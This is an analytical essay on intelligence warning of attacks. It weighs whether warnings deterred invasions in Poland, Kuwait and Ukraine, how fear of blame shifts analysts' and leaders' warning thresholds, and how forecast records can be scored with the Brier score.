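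Polish History's *December 1980 the Soviet invasion of Poland* also describes Brezhnev trying to make the Poles act against Solidarity themselves. On 26 November several members of the Polish party's Political Bureau urged decisive action, but the Bureau made no final decision, and the Soviet leaders resolved to press harder. Stanisław Kania, the Polish party leader, feared that a failed attempt at martial law might bring in Soviet troops anyway.

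These accounts can be reconciled, because an army can prepare an invasion in earnest while its political leaders hope never to order it. Soviet intentions would then have been conditional, like those of the undecided president in the invented crisis, and an American warning could have mattered only by making the fallback of invasion less attractive.

The order of events limits the claim further. Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, and Kania later recalled Brezhnev telling him there that Soviet troops would stay out for the time being. If that was the decision, Carter's first statement could have influenced it, but his second, on 7 December, came too late. Kania had also told Brezhnev that Poles would resist. The Strategic Warning Staff had already judged that the Soviets saw heavy resistance by Polish troops as increasingly possible, and Soviet forces were tied down in Afghanistan.

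Some invented figures show how much a strong rival explanation can lower the chance that a warning prevented an attack. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that Moscow meant to invade, and that any such plan had a 60 per cent chance of collapsing because of the Poles, a 20 per cent chance of collapsing because of Carter's warnings and a 20 per cent chance of going ahead. Given that no invasion came, the chance that Carter's warnings prevented one would be 8 in 92, or about 9 per cent.

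Later events favour the view that invasion was a fallback. MacEachin recounts that on the evening of 12 December 1981 the Polish regime used its own army and security forces to suppress Solidarity. Washington had run a second, quieter campaign against Soviet intervention that spring, but it gave no comparable public warning of martial law. If officials took the absence of an invasion in December 1980 as proof that they had understood the danger, they had less reason to consider that it might come from the Polish regime itself.

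### Kuwait, October 1994

In early October 1994 Iraq moved two divisions of the Republican Guard, its best troops, towards Kuwait. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and held it until an American-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. American intelligence saw the movement, and within days President Bill Clinton was sending ground troops, aircraft and an aircraft carrier to the region. On 10 October, as these forces were starting to arrive, Iraq announced that it would pull its troops back. On 15 October the UN Security Council passed a resolution demanding that Iraq not send the units south again.

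Here the response was military as well as verbal, so it changed what an attack could have achieved. Iraq could hardly have missed it, and withdrew soon afterwards. It is less clear that Iraq had intended to attack. It was trying to get the United Nations to lift economic sanctions, and the show of force on the border could have been a demand for attention. A government that only wanted attention would have had it by 10 October and would have had every reason to leave before a war started, so the timing of the withdrawal fits a deterred attack and a bid for attention equally well.

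The summer of 1990 provides a rough comparison. Iraq massed Republican Guard divisions on the same border that July, and many American officials and Arab leaders took the move as pressure on Kuwait over oil and debt. The visible American response was weak, little more than a small exercise with the United Arab Emirates, and Iraq invaded on 2 August. When the same leader later made a similar move, the visible response was strong and he withdrew.

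But the two situations differed in other ways. By 1994 Iraq had lost much of its army, American aircraft were patrolling over southern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein had learned that the United States would fight for Kuwait. These facts made him less likely to plan an invasion, and made a prompt deployment likely to stop one if he did. If the deployment would have deterred nine planned invasions in ten, and there was a 40 per cent chance that he planned one, the earlier table gives a 38 per cent chance that the deployment prevented a war. A critic who thinks the chance of a plan was only 10 per cent gets 9 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from assumptions about what Saddam intended, so better proof that the deployment impressed him would not settle the disagreement.

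Clinton did not have to settle whether Iraq was bluffing in 1994 either. In 1990 officials had waited to see whether Iraq's build-up was a bluff and had guessed wrong. The 1994 deployment cost little compared with another war, so it made sense even if an attack seemed fairly unlikely.

### Ukraine, 2021–22

In March and April 2021, Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in occupied Crimea. Western governments expressed alarm, and on 13 April President Joe Biden telephoned Vladimir Putin and proposed a summit. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that the troops had completed their exercise and would return to base by 1 May. Some units left heavy equipment behind, within reach of the border.

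The invasion of February 2022 does not show that Putin had planned one for April 2021. He may have wanted a summit, which he was offered, or he may have been rehearsing an invasion or postponing one. Western governments had made only modest military moves, so the argument that they deterred him is weaker than it is for Kuwait. Russia left equipment behind, which suggests that it was keeping the option of invading open. The sound judgment in May 2021 was that the danger had fallen but could return quickly. Anyone who dismissed the spring build-up as a bluff had a precedent for dismissing the next one.

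That build-up began in the autumn. In November, CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow to deliver a warning, and the United States declassified intelligence at a pace that The Cipher Brief calls rare in modern American practice. Officials released estimates of the force Russia was assembling and described Russian plans to stage a pretext for war. When Russia said in mid-February that some troops were leaving, American officials replied that it had added several thousand.

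On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, US secretary of state Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, launch air strikes and advance on Kyiv. He acknowledged that some people doubted the information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong. If Russia did not invade, he said, the United States would be relieved that Russia had changed course and would gladly accept any criticism. He said Russia could show a change of course by announcing without qualification that it would not invade and by sending its troops and tanks back to barracks.

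Russia intended to attack Ukraine, the United States had made its knowledge public, and Burns had made sure that the Kremlin heard, but Russia still invaded. Publicity mainly takes away surprise, so it deters an attacker who needs surprise to win, and Putin seems to have expected a quick victory without it. Biden had already said that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine, and the threatened sanctions evidently did not outweigh what Putin hoped to gain.

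The warning was confirmed because it failed to deter the invasion. If Putin had sent his army home on 20 February, the same intelligence would have looked to many people like a repeat of the error over Iraqi weapons, and Blinken would have received the criticism he had offered to accept. Much of that criticism would have been unfair. If there was a 90 per cent chance that Russia planned to invade, and a 50 per cent chance that the warnings would stop it from carrying out such a plan, then the absence of an invasion would have left an 82 per cent chance that the warnings had prevented one. Strong evidence of intention, collected before the outcome, makes a claim of deterrence believable, and the United States had published a good deal of such evidence.

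A warning can also reduce the harm from an attack that it does not stop, and this benefit is much easier to see. One company's intelligence team, whose leader wrote the commentary in The Cipher Brief, predicted the start of the war in Ukraine to within the correct 24 hours, and the company moved its people before the tanks crossed the border. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures. The American warning about Ukraine supports this view, because it was accurate and useful to those who acted on it but did not deter the attack.

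### Whether "our warning prevented it" excuses any mistake

An official who has raised a false alarm can always say that the alert frightened the enemy off, and the absence of an attack can't disprove it. Merton noticed that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right. An official who claims to have prevented an attack can similarly cite the fact that none came.

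Two American commentators argued over such a claim in July 2015, after US agencies had warned of possible terrorism over the Independence Day holiday and no attack came. Peter Bergen, a journalist who specialises in terrorism, wrote for CNN that the government had cried wolf. He said it had no specific intelligence, local governments and businesses had spent heavily on security, and some people had changed their holiday plans. He also argued that counterterrorism should protect people from fear as well as from attacks, so exaggerated alerts defeat its purpose.

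Maxwell (2015), in *Chicken Little or Attacking Terrorist Strategy?*, replied that Bergen could not know any of this without seeing the intelligence. The agencies might have had specific reports they could not publish without exposing their sources. Extra vigilance might have persuaded terrorists to scrap an attack. Maxwell wrote that a government has failed if it gives no warning before an attack, and that pundits will say it has also failed if it warns and nothing happens. He concluded that officials deserved credit for a holiday without an attack.

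Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel, was right that a quiet weekend does not prove a false alarm. But it is no reason to credit the government either, and by doing so Maxwell made the mistake he had accused Bergen of. If there was a 2 per cent chance that someone had planned an attack for that weekend, and the alert would have deterred half of such plans, the chance that it prevented one was about 1 per cent. An alert over a 2 per cent risk may still have been sensible if it cost little, so Bergen's complaint about costs matters, and it can be checked without knowing anything about the terrorists.

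The day after Maxwell's article appeared, FBI director James Comey said that the bureau had arrested more than ten people in the previous four weeks and had disrupted plots to kill people, some of them probably linked to the holiday. He gave few details. If he was right, the threat was real, contrary to the impression Bergen gave. But the arrests explain the quiet weekend better than the public alert does, because they leave names and charges that a court can test.

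When the evidence behind an alert is secret, someone outside the agencies should review it so that the public does not have to take their word. A legislative committee or an inspector with the right clearances could read the reports and say whether they supported the alert, without revealing a source. The reviewer should also see what the service wrote before the alert: how likely it thought an attack was, which enemy it had in mind, what that enemy would be able to see of the response, and what he would probably do if deterred. An official who mentions deterrence only after no attack has come is much less credible than one who predicted the signs of it.

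A long record also makes it harder for a service to claim that its alerts deterred attacks. Alerts that deter some attackers will fail to deter others, so a service that claims many successes should also have issued some alerts that were followed by attacks. Suppose a service says that ten of its alerts each stopped a planned attack, and no attack has ever followed one of its alerts. If an alert stops half of planned attacks, the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in a thousand. The service would have to argue that its alerts almost always work, which is possible if each alert involves a large military deployment against a weak enemy, but hard to believe if it is only a press release. It is much more likely that most of the ten supposed attackers had no plan to attack.

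## Correcting for the way blame falls on analysts and leaders

The cost-loss rule gives the warning threshold that would be best for the country. But analysts and leaders also have careers to protect, and the blame they expect for false alarms and missed threats can lead them to use a different threshold.

### How private penalties move the threshold

Suppose that an analyst's superiors will punish her ten times as severely for a missed warning as for a false alarm, and that she cares only about avoiding punishment. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *M* the penalty for a miss and *F* the penalty for a false alarm. Her expected penalty is *pM* if she stays silent and (1 − *p*)*F* if she warns, so she warns when

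(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, or *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*).

With *M* = 10 and *F* = 1, her threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The formula leaves out the cost of an alert and the loss from an attack, so she will warn at 9 per cent whether the government would respond by cancelling leave or by calling up every reservist.

One might expect an analyst who fears misses so much to overwarn, but that depends on the response. The national thresholds below come from earlier examples:

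| Response | National threshold | Effect of the analyst's 9% threshold | Penalty ratio that would give the national threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersing aircraft and cancelling leave | 0.5% | She warns too late | 199 to 1 |
| The standard alert in the border example | 2% | She warns too late | 49 to 1 |
| A full call-up lasting weeks | 20% | She warns too early | 4 to 1 |

In the border example, raising the threshold from 2 to 9 per cent would cut the attacks that the service warns of from 3.8 to 2.6. This analyst underwarns even though she fears a miss ten times as much as a false alarm. No single ratio of penalties can suit every response, so a service can't solve the problem just by making the two penalties more equal.

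Her superiors may also punish her for a correct warning that prevented an attack, because they see only that no attack happened. If alerts stop half of all planned attacks, this risk of punishment raises her threshold for warning only slightly, to 9.5 per cent. If the two penalties were equal, it would raise the threshold from 50 to 67 per cent.

### Why a vague warning protects its author

The analyst has a third option, which is to write that Toria "could attack in the coming weeks, although its leaders may prefer to keep up the pressure". If Toria attacks, she can point to the first half of the sentence, and if it doesn't, to the second. Suppose that this cuts each penalty by four-fifths:

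| What she writes | Penalty if an attack comes | Penalty if no attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A clear warning | 0 | 1 |
| A vague warning | 2 | 0.2 |

The vague warning is then her safest choice whenever the probability of attack is between about 2 and 29 per cent. In that range, a minister has several measures to choose from and most needs to know the odds.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, made up a typical forecast about North Korea. It says the regime will "quite likely" continue its threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp shift towards either confrontation or conciliation. An analyst who wrote this could claim to have been right after anything from a nuclear attack on Seoul to economic reform.

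*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* provides some systematic evidence of how common such language is. Researchers extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports but could translate only 2,013 of them into probabilities, because the other 44 per cent were too unclear. The study doesn't show why the analysts wrote that way. Some may have been protecting themselves, while others may have followed house style or had no clear probability in mind.

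### Whether analysts overwarn

Inquiries after major surprises push analysts to warn more. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reviewed five critiques of American intelligence analysis from the 1990s, some of which followed failures to warn, such as those before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and India's nuclear tests in 1998. A commission on missile threats led by Donald Rumsfeld wanted analysts to consider alarming possibilities, such as a hostile state buying or stealing missiles, as long as they could not rule them out. In Davis's account, none of the five critiques examined a warning about something that then did not happen. He added that neither CIA analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings, so analysts learned mostly from failures.

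These inquiries show why analysts might overwarn, but not that they did. The errors that prompted them were mostly missed warnings.

Complaints of overwarning come from the people who receive the warnings. Davis's 2003 essay describes a senior policymaker who was indignant about a "bureaucratic imperative to warn" to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. This is one official's view, with no count of how many warnings were unjustified. A quota could also produce too many warnings even if no analyst feared blame.

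Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies alternate between missing threats and raising false alarms, which they call "accountability ping-pong". Like McClelland, they point to the criticism of American intelligence over 11 September 2001 and then over Iraq's supposed weapons. On their theory, an agency moves back and forth along the same signal detection curve. After missing an attack, it lowers its threshold for warning, gains a reputation for crying wolf, and raises the threshold again until it misses another attack.

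If Tetlock and Mellers are right, analysts overwarn after disasters and underwarn after embarrassing false alarms. But they argue this without measuring it, and their two examples fit it only loosely. The Iraq estimate was about weapons that supposedly already existed, so it was not a warning of attack. A test would compare an agency's hits and false alarms before and after each scandal. Few agencies could supply the figures, because most do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

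Larger studies have measured judgment in general. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were also prone to false positives, which here means believing false statements. Friedman tested this by reversing the wording of questions, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). He asked half of one group for the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than the Islamic State.

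If warnings have the same bias, analysts will give a higher probability of war when a minister asks whether Toria will attack than when he asks whether it will hold back. Asking both questions would be an easy way to check. But Friedman did not study warnings or vary the penalties for error, so his results can't show that fear of blame causes overwarning.

Research on actual intelligence reports points to a different error, underconfidence, in which the probabilities given are too close to 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts and found them very well calibrated. Underconfidence was the main fault, both there and in the later study of 2,013 forecasts. It was worse for forecasts that mattered more to policy, as one would expect if analysts hedge when they have more to lose.

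Underconfident analysts understate the chance of likely events and overstate the chance of unlikely ones. Suppose events that analysts call 20 per cent likely happen only 10 per cent of the time. A government that acts on any probability above 15 per cent would then respond to warnings it should have let pass. Such analysts could therefore overwarn about unlikely attacks and underwarn about likely ones. These studies covered geopolitical forecasts of many kinds, so they don't establish that analysts do this with attacks.

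Clear evidence of overwarning would not prove that blame caused it. In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, Woocher (2008) predicted from psychological research that analysts would overestimate risks and policymakers would resist acting, without assuming that either group feared punishment. People remember coups that happened better than coups that could have happened but didn't, and imagining an event in detail makes it seem more likely. Policymakers tend to prefer risking a large loss later to accepting a certain small loss now. Woocher called this account "far from definitive", partly because some of the biases could work in either direction.

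### Why leaders may not act and analysts may hold back

A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that leaders face the opposite incentive from analysts. If a leader acts on a warning and no attack follows, the harm to him is visible and personal. He loses political capital, damages relationships and gets a reputation for crying wolf. If he fails to act and the attack comes, he shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors.

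If the total penalty for inaction is still ten times the penalty for a needless alert, but five officials share the penalty for inaction equally, each leader faces a penalty of 2 for inaction and 1 for a needless alert. His threshold for acting is therefore 1/3, or 33 per cent. The analyst warns at 9 per cent, but the leader ignores her until the probability is more than three times as high. If she realises this, she may be tempted to exaggerate.

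After an attack, a written warning proves that the leader knew of the danger. This can give him more reason to act, but it can also make him wish that the analyst had told him in person or not at all.

Davis mentioned a related idea, "inconvenient warning", which some observers used to explain the government's inaction before 11 September 2001. In this view, officials accepted that the threat was real but were less committed to that conclusion than they might have been if they had reached it themselves, so they were unwilling to make the political and economic sacrifices that acting on it required. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the event, and one case is not enough to test it.

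Analysts may also hold back warnings, as anecdotes from the October 1973 war suggest. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis quotes a CIA supervisor of military analysts, who said the team had decided "not to panic until we saw 'X'". When X happened, they waited for Y, and then for Z so as not to get ahead of the Israelis, and by then the war had started. The chairman of the American warning committee was ready to sound an alarm two weeks in a row, but both times he deferred to the CIA's Middle East experts.

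These people may have feared looking foolish, but Davis blamed their mindset. The experts believed that Egypt's and Syria's leaders would not start a war they expected to lose, and discounted evidence to the contrary. The supervisor was also speaking a decade later, and Davis cautioned that "analysis by anecdote" was no substitute for systematic surveys or controlled experiments.

The evidence that analysts stay silent to please their leaders is mostly indirect. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that analysts who depend entirely on politicians' approval may become sycophants. They also suggest that analysts who expect punishment for events beyond their control may all make the same forecast, since they can't all be fired. Their evidence for such herding comes from mutual fund managers. In experiments on accountability in general, having to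 answer to someone sometimes improves people's calibration and sometimes makes them more defensive or risk-averse.

### Giving probabilities as numbers

Vague wording would protect analysts less if they had to attach a probability to each warning. According to Tetlock and Mellers, intelligence officials have usually given three reasons for refusing to do so: numbers imply too much rigour, words convey uncertainty better, and unique events have no probabilities. The first is weak because an analyst who is very unsure can give a wide range, and the second because a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. The third is stronger, but it applies only to judging a single forecast, not a long series of them.

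Fear of blame may be the main reason analysts avoid giving numerical probabilities, even if they don't say so. If an analyst writes "10 per cent" and the attack comes, her critics can quote that figure against her even if the estimate was sound. Numbers also don't remove the temptation to exaggerate, since an analyst who believes the chance is 5 per cent can still write 15.

Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit compromised by assigning numbers to their forecasts but leaving the numbers out of the reports sent to readers, according to the Canadian public-affairs magazine Policy Options. The numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean and made it possible to check the forecasts later. Leaving them out of the reports spares analysts some public embarrassment, but it also means that ministers still see only the words.

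### Letting those who bear the costs set the threshold

If ministers decide in advance which measures they will take at which probabilities, the analyst only has to estimate the probability. Her superiors can then judge her on the estimate, not on whether the alert proved necessary. Davis went further and wanted policy officials to help choose the topics, methods and indicators for strategic warning. When the indicators crossed an agreed threshold, the officials would recognise their own reasoning and be more willing to act. His rough model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence professionals write assessments together.

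Tetlock and Mellers point out that few politicians would want to admit to accepting any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city. But zero tolerance for misses, taken literally, means unlimited tolerance for false alarms. A politician may therefore prefer to leave the threshold unstated and blame the agency afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that a leader who finds even a 1 per cent risk intolerable should defend that view in public rather than press analysts for a higher estimate.

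That pressure could get worse once a threshold exists. If an estimate of 20 per cent triggers a call-up, a minister who wants to avoid one has a reason to argue for 19. Davis acknowledged that policymakers might dominate a shared process, and cited Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as reminders of that risk. He relied on leaders to punish abuses, which would not help if the leaders were applying the pressure. A better safeguard is to file the analysts' estimate before the minister sees it and record any later change with the reason for it.

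Most of the burden also falls on people other than ministers, such as reservists, their employers and residents near the border. A legislative committee could represent them when the government sets its thresholds, though it would add delay and might leak.

### Recording decisions at the time

After an attack, people exaggerate how foreseeable it was and tend to judge decisions by their results. Woocher notes that this hindsight bias is stronger for events that happened than for events that did not, so people are likely to overlook successful prevention and overstate how obvious a missed attack should have been. A record made before the event is better evidence for an inquiry than memory. It should include the estimated probability of an attack, the evidence, the measures that leaders considered, their reasons for choosing among them and any dissent.

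The record should also name the assumptions on which the judgment depends. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, but they rarely examined this assumption or made clear how much their judgment depended on it. Douglas MacEachin, who later ran the CIA's analysis, wanted analysts to state such "linchpins" and list signs that would undermine them. A reader who had that list in July 1990 could have asked whether the Iraqi troops on Kuwait's border contradicted the assumption that Iraq still needed to recover.

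People who know that an inquiry may read the record will write it with the inquiry in mind. Analysts may add caveats, and ministers may hold their real discussions off the record. Tetlock and Mellers warn that checks on procedure can turn into a bureaucratic ritual that makes an agency look rigorous. A short form that requires one probability and one decision leaves less room for this than a long memorandum, but people can still leave out what they don't want recorded.

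### Reviewing quiet periods as well as disasters

An inquiry that looks only at attacks will almost always favour a lower threshold. In the border example, lowering the threshold from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent would give warning of 4.8 of the five attacks instead of 4, but raise false alarms from 50 to 199. Investigators who examined only the attacks would see the improvement but not the 149 extra false alarms.

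A service could correct this by also reviewing a random sample of weeks in which nothing happened, including weeks with no warning. Reviewers should see only what analysts knew at the time. This is easy to arrange for an ordinary week but hardly possible for a famous disaster, because reviewers already know the outcome.

Some analysts doubt that quiet periods can teach much. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, quotes one who objects that a forecast may have been accurate even if the event did not occur. That is true, but reviewers can still judge whether the evidence supported the stated probability. Time is a more practical difficulty. Policy Options notes that careful tracking of past forecasts takes so long that intelligence organisations hardly ever do it. Reviewing ten random weeks a year would be manageable, though few politicians would read the results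 without a disaster to explain.

### Changing what people are punished for

Another approach, which has the best experimental support, is to reward accuracy itself. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Some had to answer for how they reached their forecasts, some for whether they were right, some for both and some for neither. Forecasters who had to answer for something did better than those who did not, and holding people responsible for being right improved their accuracy.

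The result may not carry over to warnings of attack. A tournament can include many questions that resolve within months, whereas an analyst may see no attack in her whole career. The tournament's forecasters also did not face the public anger that follows a missed attack. Another problem is that people learn to manipulate measures of success. Tetlock and Mellers mention that managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, changed the timing of shipments to make sure they did. An analyst could improve her score by choosing easy questions.

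For leaders, the commentary in The Cipher Brief recommends making one named person responsible for turning warnings into action. In the earlier example, five officials would no longer share the blame for inaction, and the threshold would fall from 33 to 9 per cent. But 9 per cent would be too low for a full call-up, and the named official might order one just to protect himself.

The commentary also calls for senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning of something that did not happen. This would directly reduce the penalty for a needless alert, but it could also protect officials who had acted carelessly. Leaders could limit the defence to those who had recorded their reasons beforehand and chosen a measure that fitted the stated probability. They would have to apply the same standard to an official who decided not to act on a 1 per cent risk of an attack that then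 happened, which would be much harder in the week afterwards.

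## Scoring a record of warnings against what happened

To reward accuracy, a service has to measure it. The arithmetic is simple if analysts write down the right things beforehand. But attacks are so rare that, even with good records, it takes a very long time to tell which of two services is better at warning of them.

### Keeping a record

A reviewer can score a forecast only if it specifies an event, a period and a probability, as in "There is a 30 per cent chance that at least a battalion of Torian troops will cross the border before 1 June." Two independent reviewers should be able to agree in June on whether that happened. They could not score "Toria may become more aggressive", which specifies no event, period or probability. A reviewer can add an undated warning to the record once the service gives it a range of dates.

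The service also needs a forecast for every border in every period. If analysts record a number only when they are worried, the record will omit missed warnings and quiet periods, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from it.

Analysts' memories cannot reliably fill gaps in the record of warnings. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) cites research in which political analysts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they had been.

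To score reports that contain no numbers, Lehner and colleagues asked five readers what probability each forecast implied, then asked experts who had not seen the forecasts whether the events had happened. In a 2007 US estimate on Iraq, one forecast was that outside powers were unlikely to be "a major driver of violence". The readers' figures for it ranged from 70 to 85 per cent, close enough to be averaged. The outcome was harder to settle, because one expert's answer meant the forecast was definitely wrong and another expert could not answer.

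The readers' own opinions may also affect the numbers. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* raises this objection to a study in which readers inferred probabilities from American reports. The inferred probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' personal forecasts, so the scores may have reflected the readers' own views as much as the content of the reports.

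### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Analysts get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes the chance of attack is 5 per cent can expect a score of 0.0475 if she writes 5 per cent, 0.05 if she writes zero and 0.0575 if she writes 15 per cent.

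The score has three parts:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − discrimination,

where *b* is the share of periods in which the event happened. The first part is the same for every service that watches the same borders. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event then happened. Discrimination measures how well the service separates events from non-events. It is the average squared gap between how often the event followed each stated probability and how often it happened overall.

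The invented service that watched ten borders for twenty years saw 10 attacks in 200 periods. Eight came in the 27 periods when it warned and two in the 173 when it did not. The table gives the scores of four services that might have watched those borders:

| What the service says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 5% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
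| 30% in the 27 periods, 1% in the others | 0.0000 | 0.0095 | 0.0380 |
| 80% in the 27 periods, 1% in the others | 0.0343 | 0.0095 | 0.0723 |

Like the share of correct calls, the Brier score hardly penalises a service that never warns. The service that always says zero scores only 0.012 worse than the best service, which warned of eight attacks in ten. The service that always says 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are as uninformative as those of the service that always says zero. The exaggerating service has the worst score, even though it separates dangerous periods from quiet ones as well as the best service does.

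### Accuracy and the use of a warning

A minister would still benefit more from the exaggerating service than from the silent one. If, as before, an alert costs 1 and halves a possible loss of 100, responding to all 27 warnings would cost 27 and save 400, while the silent service would save nothing.

Exaggeration does harm when the response is expensive. If an alert cost 25, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and a minister who believed the 80 per cent figure would spend 675 to save 400. A minister who knew the service's record could correct the exaggeration by reading 80 per cent as 30 per cent, but no correction can extract information from a service that gives the same figure every time.

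Chan (1979) argued in *The Intelligence of Stupidity* that assessments of warning forecasts must consider the policy context in which people make and use them, as well as their accuracy. In the example, the same forecasts help a minister choosing a cheap measure and harm one choosing an expensive measure. A reviewer therefore needs to know which decisions the forecasts were meant to inform.

### Case studies that include only failures

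Chan also warned that retrospective case studies contain important biases, so readers should be cautious about explanations given after a warning has failed. One bias comes from studying only failures. Suppose an inquiry into ten missed attacks finds that two agencies had failed to share an important report before nine of them. To judge whether this helped cause the failures, the inquiry would also need to examine attacks that the agencies did warn of. If they had also failed to share a report before nine out of ten of those, the lapse would not distinguish failure from success. If they had failed to share one before only three of the ten, it would deserve attention.

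Investigators also need to check how often a sign of attack appears in quiet periods. Suppose the chance of attack is 5 per cent, and the enemy's radios fall silent before nine attacks in ten but also in half of all quiet periods. Silence then raises the chance of attack to only about 9 per cent. Investigators who study only attacks would see a sign that was nearly always present and wonder how anyone had missed it.

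Whaley's figures on false alerts are more useful than a collection of failures because they include attacks that did not achieve surprise, but they leave out quiet periods.

After a failure, a common proposal is to have several agencies assess the same threat. Chan thought that such a system was unlikely to solve the problem and might make it worse. One way it could do so is by producing more false alarms. If five agencies each independently raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, at least one will raise a false alarm in about 23 per cent of those weeks. With more agencies, an inquiry after an attack is also more likely to find one that had predicted it, whether through skill or luck.

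### What Canadian intelligence forecasts show

Mandel and Barnes avoided choosing cases by outcome by examining the forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those forecasts had numerical probabilities. Two experts from outside the analysts' unit judged the outcomes, and agreed on 90 per cent of a sample both had checked. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly. Excluding these and a few others left 1,514.

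The average Brier score was 0.074. In 94 per cent of cases the forecast was on the correct side of 50 per cent, and the forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones did. The main analysis left out vague forecasts, which could have made the results look better than they were. To test this, Mandel and Barnes gave every forecast without a number a probability of 50 per cent, which raised the score only to 0.097.

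The analysts' stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's scale, such as from 75 per cent to 90 or from 10 per cent to zero, would have cut the gap to about 5 points.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) objected in *Judging political judgment* that the questions may have been easy. Fifty-nine per cent of the forecasts covered less than six months, and more than half received a nearly perfect score. The experts had also rated the difficulty of the questions after the outcomes were known, when any event can look easy to predict.

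In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes answered the objection that easy questions explain the good scores, using the 2,013 forecasts that were clear enough to score. The reports' main judgments were as accurate as the other forecasts. Near-certain forecasts, which should have been the easy ones, separated events from non-events less well than the rest. These results make the objection less likely to be right, but they do not show how the same analysts would have done on harder questions.

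These scores also assume that readers understand the analysts' words as intended. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy falls substantially when readers interpret terms such as "likely" for themselves.

### What officials' quick judgments show

Jeffrey Friedman reports much worse scores in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials at four military education institutions in North America and Europe each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time.

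Friedman tested officials for false positives by reversing the wording of questions. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. However, 32 per cent of the statements that the officials called 10 per cent likely turned out to be true. A minister with the same habits might dismiss a threat too readily once he had decided it was unlikely.

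Some officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants before answering the questions. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, and they would still have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

The Canadian scores are not directly comparable with these, because the questions differed in difficulty. The officials also answered alone and quickly, and most of their questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Specialists wrote the Canadian forecasts, often consulting colleagues, and their managers reviewed the forecasts. An office could therefore plausibly produce cautious, accurate reports for a minister whose own first impressions are overconfident.

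### Why these scores say little about surprise attacks

The first part of the Canadian Brier score was 0.240, which implies that the forecast events happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time. In the border example, an attack comes in 0.5 per cent of weeks. Forecasters who are good at telling apart two fairly common outcomes may not be as good at picking out one week in 200, especially when the enemy is trying to make that week look like the others.

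The Canadian scale also had no value between zero and 10 per cent. One forecast was that it was "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months. If neither did, the forecast would have received an excellent score of 0.01. But the thresholds for cheap precautions in the earlier examples were 0.5 and 2 per cent, so a minister needs to know whether such a chance is closer to 1 per cent or to 10. The adjustment that improved the overall scores would have changed this forecast to zero, and a minister relying on it would have taken no precautions.

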